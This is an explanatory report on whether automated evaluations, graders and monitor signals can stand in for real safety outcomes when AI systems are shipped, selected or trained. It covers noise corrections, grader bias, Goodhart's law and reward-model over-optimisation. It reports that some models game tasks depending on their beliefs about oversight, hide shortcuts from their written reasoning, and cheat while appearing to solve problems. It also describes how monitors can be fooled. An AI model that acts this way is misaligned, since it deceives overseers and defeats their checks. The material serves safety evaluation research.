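The paper's example is a customer-support agent. The evaluation measures the share of replies that correctly resolve a request, and the outcome is the share of requests resolved without a handover to a person or a repeat contact within seven days. The true squared correlation is 0.6, so effects on the evaluation account for 60% of the variation in effects on the outcome. With α set at 10%, the rule ships changes that improve the evaluation by at least 2.94 percentage points and kills those that worsen it by at least 3.02 points.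 It ships 14% of changes and kills 6%, and the other 80% still need a live test. If the squared correlation were 0.3, the rule would ship under 3% of changes and kill under 1%.

### When the record misleads

Measurement noise can make a useful evaluation look nearly worthless. Each measured effect has a reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between changes:

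reliability = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of measurement error)

In the support example, the reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 for the evaluation and 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for the outcome. The observed squared correlation is the product of both reliabilities and the true value:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that looked only at its records might abandon the evaluation. Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known measurement variances before calculating the correlation. In simulations with 200 past changes, the correction removed most of the error, though the estimates were still imprecise when the data were very noisy.

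Other flaws make an evaluation look better than it is. If the team calculates both effects from the same user sessions, the same chance errors affect both and look like a real relationship. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98 when the true value was 0.60. A record limited to changes that passed an earlier screening can produce an estimate of 1, because screening narrows the range of effects so much that the correction subtracts more noise than the record contains.

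Mixing different kinds of change can also make an evaluation look more predictive than it is. If prompt edits have small effects on both the evaluation and the outcome, and model upgrades have large effects on both, the evaluation will seem to predict the outcome even if it can't tell a good upgrade from a bad one. Schultzberg gives an example in which the squared correlation is zero within each of two groups but 0.81 when they are combined. A team should therefore define the kind of change before it looks at the results.

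### Graders that err differently before and after

If a grader has the same error rates on both versions, its errors shrink the measured effect but do not reverse it. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, and a change raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The grader accepts 58.55% of replies before the change and 60.25% after it, so the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2.

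But a change can also affect how well the grader works. If the new version writes in a style that the grader likes less, so that it accepts only 87% of the good replies, the figures are:

before: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

after: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

A real improvement of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Adding more test tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Schultzberg notes that AI graders are known to favour their own writing, so this could easily happen when a team switches models.

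The same problem can make a system look safer. Suppose a change leaves the failure rate at 10%, but the new version writes less about what it is doing, so the grader's recall falls from 90% to 60%. Ignoring false flags, the measured failure rate drops from 9% to 6%. This may partly explain the drop in flags for GPT-6 Astra. To detect the problem, people need to label a sample of runs from both versions, since a grader that was accurate on the old version may not be on the new one.

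### A test on 183 headline experiments

Schultzberg tried the full method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. The AI model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described the article, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, 183 experiments remained.

The squared correlation between the ratings and the clicks was only 0.023, even after correction for noise. Noise was not the main problem, as the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. Under the rule, shipping a headline at a 10% risk would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to a live test.

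This shows that the rule can detect when an evaluation is not good enough. The result is weak evidence about evaluations in general, because people don't necessarily click on a clear headline. The experiments also changed headlines rather than AI systems, and each of the ten types of headline change had at most 27 experiments, too few to rule out a relationship within a single type.

### The record a safety team would need

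To use such a rule for failures, a safety team would need a record of many past changes of the same kind, including those that did harm. For each change, the record should give its effects on the signal and the failure rate, measured on separate runs, and the uncertainty of both. As with alarms that stop runs, the team would also have to exempt a random share of changes from the rule and test them live.

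A team with only 100 past changes may ship more harmful or useless changes than it intends. Schultzberg simulated teams that aimed for at most 5% of their shipped changes to be harmful or useless. Of the teams with 100 past changes, 20% exceeded that limit, compared with 6% of the teams with 400.

Even large online platforms often lack such a record for long-term outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but most are short, and many organisations have too few long ones to learn a surrogate from. The long ones are also a biased sample, because teams quickly end experiments that do obvious harm.

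The experts found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. In one exception, Facebook disabled filters on clickbait and similar content for some users, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. For safety, the overall finding suggests counting the failure itself whenever it is common enough.

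Serious failures rarely are. Suppose changes typically raise or lower a failure rate by a quarter, and a team wants the measured effects to have a reliability of 0.5, as in the support example. If p is the failure rate, the number of runs needed for each version is about:

n = 2 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.25²)

The number of runs needed is 128 when 20% of runs fail, and about 320,000 when one run in 10,000 fails. At that lower rate, a record of 200 changes would take 128 million runs. A team that discovers a dangerous failure will also usually want to fix it for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. If the team applies several fixes together, it can't separate their effects.

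For more common failures, a team can use the signal without relying on it completely. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, study methods that combine cheap predictions for every case with true outcomes for a random sample. In its basic form, the estimate is:

failure rate = share flagged in unchecked runs + (true failure rate − share flagged) in checked runs

If a grader flags 8% of 10,000 unchecked runs, and people find failures in 10% of 500 other runs where the grader flagged 7.6%, the estimated failure rate is 8 + (10 − 7.6) = 10.4%. Making this correction separately for each version of the system prevents differences in the grader's errors between versions from biasing the comparison. Ji and colleagues also adjust the weight given to the grader's predictions, so that with enough data the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. But if only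 one run in 10,000 fails, 500 randomly chosen runs have a 95% chance of containing no failures, in which case the checks could not show whether the grader was missing them.

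## What happens when systems are selected or trained on the signals

Judging one change by its signals is risky, and the risk grows when developers search for changes that improve the signals. A change can improve the signals by making the system fail less or by altering the signals alone, and selection favours both kinds. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them to control something. Goodhart's law, as this is called, is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

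### Four ways a signal can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. One is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for the best reading also selects for luck. Suppose a company tests several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest tool errors. That version is probably better than average, but its tools probably also happened to work well during the test, so its error rate is likely to rise in later use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to handle, because Bayes' theorem gives the expected size of the error.

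Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The desktop agent's ordinary runs failed less often when they contained less text. A developer who kept selecting for less text might eventually get an agent that stops before finishing the work, and then a short run would be a sign of failure. Past data can't show where the relationship reverses if they contain hardly any runs that short.

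In causal Goodhart, the developer changes the signal without affecting the failure. If software catches every tool error and returns an empty result instead, the tool-error rate drops to zero but the tools are still broken. Similarly, the heart drugs in CAST suppressed extra beats without saving lives.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. A contractor whose pay depends on a low alarm rate might adjust an agent to avoid alarms instead of failures. The agent can also be the other party, if its behaviour depends on how someone will grade it. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

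### Picking the best of 100

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best reading:

M = G + e

Suppose the signal is M = G + e, where G is a version's true safety and e is an error independent of G. Both G and e are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so M has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 random values from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest signal among 100 versions is on average about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.

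Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a reading is real. With both means at zero, it becomes:

E(G | M) = M × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(e))

The variances are equal, so only half of the winner's measured lead over the average version reflects true safety. Its true safety is about 1.8, which is still well above average. A developer who could observe true safety directly would have found a version at 2.5.

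| Number of versions | Winner's reading | Winner's true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

More selection still helps here, although the gap between the reading and the truth keeps growing. A developer who knows the two variances can correct for the gap by halving the reading. If the errors came from chance, retesting the winning version on new tasks would also bring its reading down to about 1.8. A second test would not help if the version itself causes the error, for example by writing in a style that the grader scores too highly.

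### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculation depends on extreme errors being very rare. They are more common if the errors are heavy-tailed, which could happen if a logging fault occasionally makes a version seem to have no problems at all. For comparison, suppose the errors still have a standard deviation of 1 but follow this curve, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve:

density of e = 2 ÷ (π × (1 + e²)²)

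The expected true safety is then very different at high readings:

| Reading | True safety, bell-curve errors | True safety, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With bell-curve errors, a reading of 10 most likely combines a true safety of 5 with an error of 5, because two values of 5 are far more probable than a value of 10 for either one. With heavy-tailed errors, about one version in 4,800 has an error above 10, while only one in 3.5 million has a true safety above 5. A reading of 10 therefore nearly always comes from a version with ordinary safety and a huge error.

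Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this more generally. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, the expected true value falls back to the average of all candidates as the required reading rises without limit. If the errors have light enough tails and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value keeps rising. In the first case, a developer who released the selected system would believe it to be exceptionally safe when it was only average. That mistake could be serious, although one commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post that grew into this paper, objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe.

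It is unclear how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which predict how much people will like a reply, and found that the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, strong selection is safe only when the signal is extremely accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish selection that has become useless from selection that does harm. By their rough estimate, when errors follow a power law, a correlation of 0.9 between signal and goal is high enough for choosing about the top half of candidates, and 0.99 is high enough for choosing the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, compared with 0.71 in the example with 100 versions.

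Heavy-tailed errors can do even more harm if they depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a case in which the worst candidates tend to have the largest favourable errors. This might describe agents that hide their mistakes. At high readings, the expected true value is then approximately:

E(G | M > m) ≈ (η ÷ m)^(b − 1)

Here η is the smallest possible error, and a higher b means a lighter tail. The average candidate has a value of 1, and the lowest possible value is 0. With η = 1 and b = 3, candidates with a reading above 10 have a true value of about 0.01, so strong selection picks almost the worst candidates available. With b = 4, the true value falls to 0.001. A lighter tail makes the result worse, the opposite of what happens with independent errors.

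### Over-optimising a reward model

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in AI come from chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, then select or train the chatbot for high scores from that model. To test how far this could go, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies, because human labels would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a chatbot's replies for the smaller models' scores, and checked the results against the large model.

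The true score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score kept rising. The researchers measured the pressure by KL divergence, which is how far the probabilities of the chatbot's replies have moved from those of the original chatbot. For picking the best of n replies, it is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed these curves:

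best of n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

training: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects how quickly errors overtake it. For best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve from results with up to 1,000 replies, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the eventual fall, because they only shrink the gain. Either the errors had a different distribution or one of the other mechanisms was involved.

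These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now old, so the shape of the curves is more useful than the exact numbers. Reward models with more parameters or more training data degraded less under optimisation, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

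gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes roughly ln M, optimising further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If failure signals behave similarly, which nobody seems to have tested, a bundle fitted to a few dozen failures would support only light selection.

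### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can train a model on a signal without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

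Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

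In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. More generally, Zhou and Tao (2026) found in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that the same low monitor reading can go with very different behaviour.

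### Four uses in order of pressure

How far a developer can trust a signal depends on how much pressure its use creates. The table continues the example with equal variances and bell-curve errors:

| Use | Average reading of the chosen system | Its true safety |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 0 | 0 |
| Rejecting the worst fifth of releases | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Choosing the best of 100 versions | 3.5 | 1.8 |
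| Training on the signal | Can keep rising | May rise, then fall |

Monitoring alone creates no direct selection pressure, since nobody uses the signals to decide which system to keep. Some pressure can still build up indirectly, because engineers who see a dashboard every day will tend to fix whatever shows up on it, and a team may later train a new model on the runs that set off no alarm. Such training would favour failures that the alarm misses.

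Rejecting a release creates little selection pressure if developers do it rarely. But if they respond to each rejection by making small changes and resubmitting, they are in effect selecting among many versions.

Choosing among candidates can only pick behaviour that some candidate already has. Training can also make rare behaviour common, and it repeats the selection at every step. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas picking the best of 60,000 replies produced a KL divergence of only about 10. But KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. For the same rise in the small model's score, they had fairly similar effects on the true score, and training reached a slightly higher peak.

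Light training on a signal can be useful. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, used a second model to check an agent's reasoning for reward hacking. Including this monitor's verdict in the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when the optimisation was light. However, it is hard to know when to stop, because the signal can keep improving after the outcome has started to get worse.

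### Whether a bundle is harder to satisfy falsely

Combining signals should help against regressional Goodhart, because separate errors partly cancel out. If each signal equals true safety plus an error with a variance of 1, the error in their average has a variance of 1 divided by the number of effective votes, from the earlier formula for AI judges. Picking the best of 100 versions then gives:

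| Score | Winner's reading | Winner's true safety |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Eight signals, independent errors | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Eight signals, errors correlated at 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Eight signals, identical errors | 3.5 | 1.8 |

If the signals' errors are independent, combining the signals recovers most of the lost gain and gives a much more accurate estimate of the selected system's safety. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of signals would raise the selected system's true safety only to about 2.05.

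Averaging gives less protection against heavy-tailed errors. If a logging fault adds 80 points to one of eight signals, the average rises by 10. Capping each signal's contribution would prevent this, as hospital scores cap each vital sign at 3 points.

A stricter rule is to accept a version only if it passes every signal. If an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing each of five signals, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000 when the errors are independent, but still 10% when they are identical. Each added signal also rejects more good versions, as with the "any" rule for alarms.

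Training is a harder test because it can improve the summed score through whichever signal is easiest to change. If an agent stops expressing doubt, the score may improve even though the agent makes more tool errors. Manheim and Garrabrant expect several metrics to behave much like one. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, but Majka and El-Mhamdi list the search for robust combinations as future work.

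A bundle of signals also can't protect anything it doesn't measure. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If improving any one feature of the world always uses up part of a limited budget, optimising for some features sacrifices the rest. The commenter objects that real improvements don't always come at the expense of something else. Still, an agent trained for short runs and few tool errors could plausibly check its work less if no signal measures checking.

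A bundle of signals is therefore harder to satisfy falsely only if the signals' errors have different causes, no single signal can outweigh the others, and it is difficult to improve all the signals together without also reducing failures. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because runs recorded before the selection or training cannot show how the system will respond to it.

### Safeguards and their costs

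The most direct safeguard is to keep some signals out of training. Someone has to check what each penalty and reward is applied to, since Google's penalty was accidentally applied to the reasoning. Keeping signals out of training also means giving up the improvements that light training on them might have brought, and they may still stop being informative. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty was not aimed at the reasoning, but the model learned to cheat while writing as though it were solving the problem.

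A developer can apply the same idea to a bundle by selecting on some signals and holding back the others as a check. In the example with eight independent signals, selecting on only five lowers the winner's true safety from 2.36 to 2.29. In return for this small loss, the developer gets a warning when the five improve and the other three do not, though such a warning is less likely if the errors in both groups have a common cause.

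Zhou and Tao recommend checking the agent's behaviour outside the training loop. Google had evidence from the solutions as well as the reasoning, so it could tell that unmentioned shortcuts had become more common. The check has to stay separate from training, because an outcome measure becomes another target if developers repeatedly optimise against it. It can also take a long time. By the 3 ÷ n rule, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, or around 100 hours of human review.

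Limits on repeated testing make it less likely that an unsafe system will pass by luck. If an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing a release test, at least one of ten such versions will pass 65% of the time, assuming independent errors. To keep the overall risk at 10%, each unsafe version could have only about a 1% chance of passing. A test that strict would reject more safe versions or need many more runs. Developers could instead reserve some tasks for the final decision only, but they would learn less from each rejection and would have to replace the tasks regularly.

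Developers also need to retest the bundle against real outcomes at regular intervals, and after any training that could have affected the signals. As part of its tests of new models, the UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor agents. In December 2026 it reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A bundle that worked on last year's model may therefore work less well on a new one, even if nobody trained on the bundle.

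Each retest needs new labelled failures, and it needs as many as a live trial to be equally precise. A company that can't do this for every version could run a smaller check each time and save the full test for major changes. With only 20 failures, a true recall of 60% could easily be measured as anything from 40% to 80%, so the smaller check would detect a collapse in the alarm's performance but would probably miss a gradual decline.
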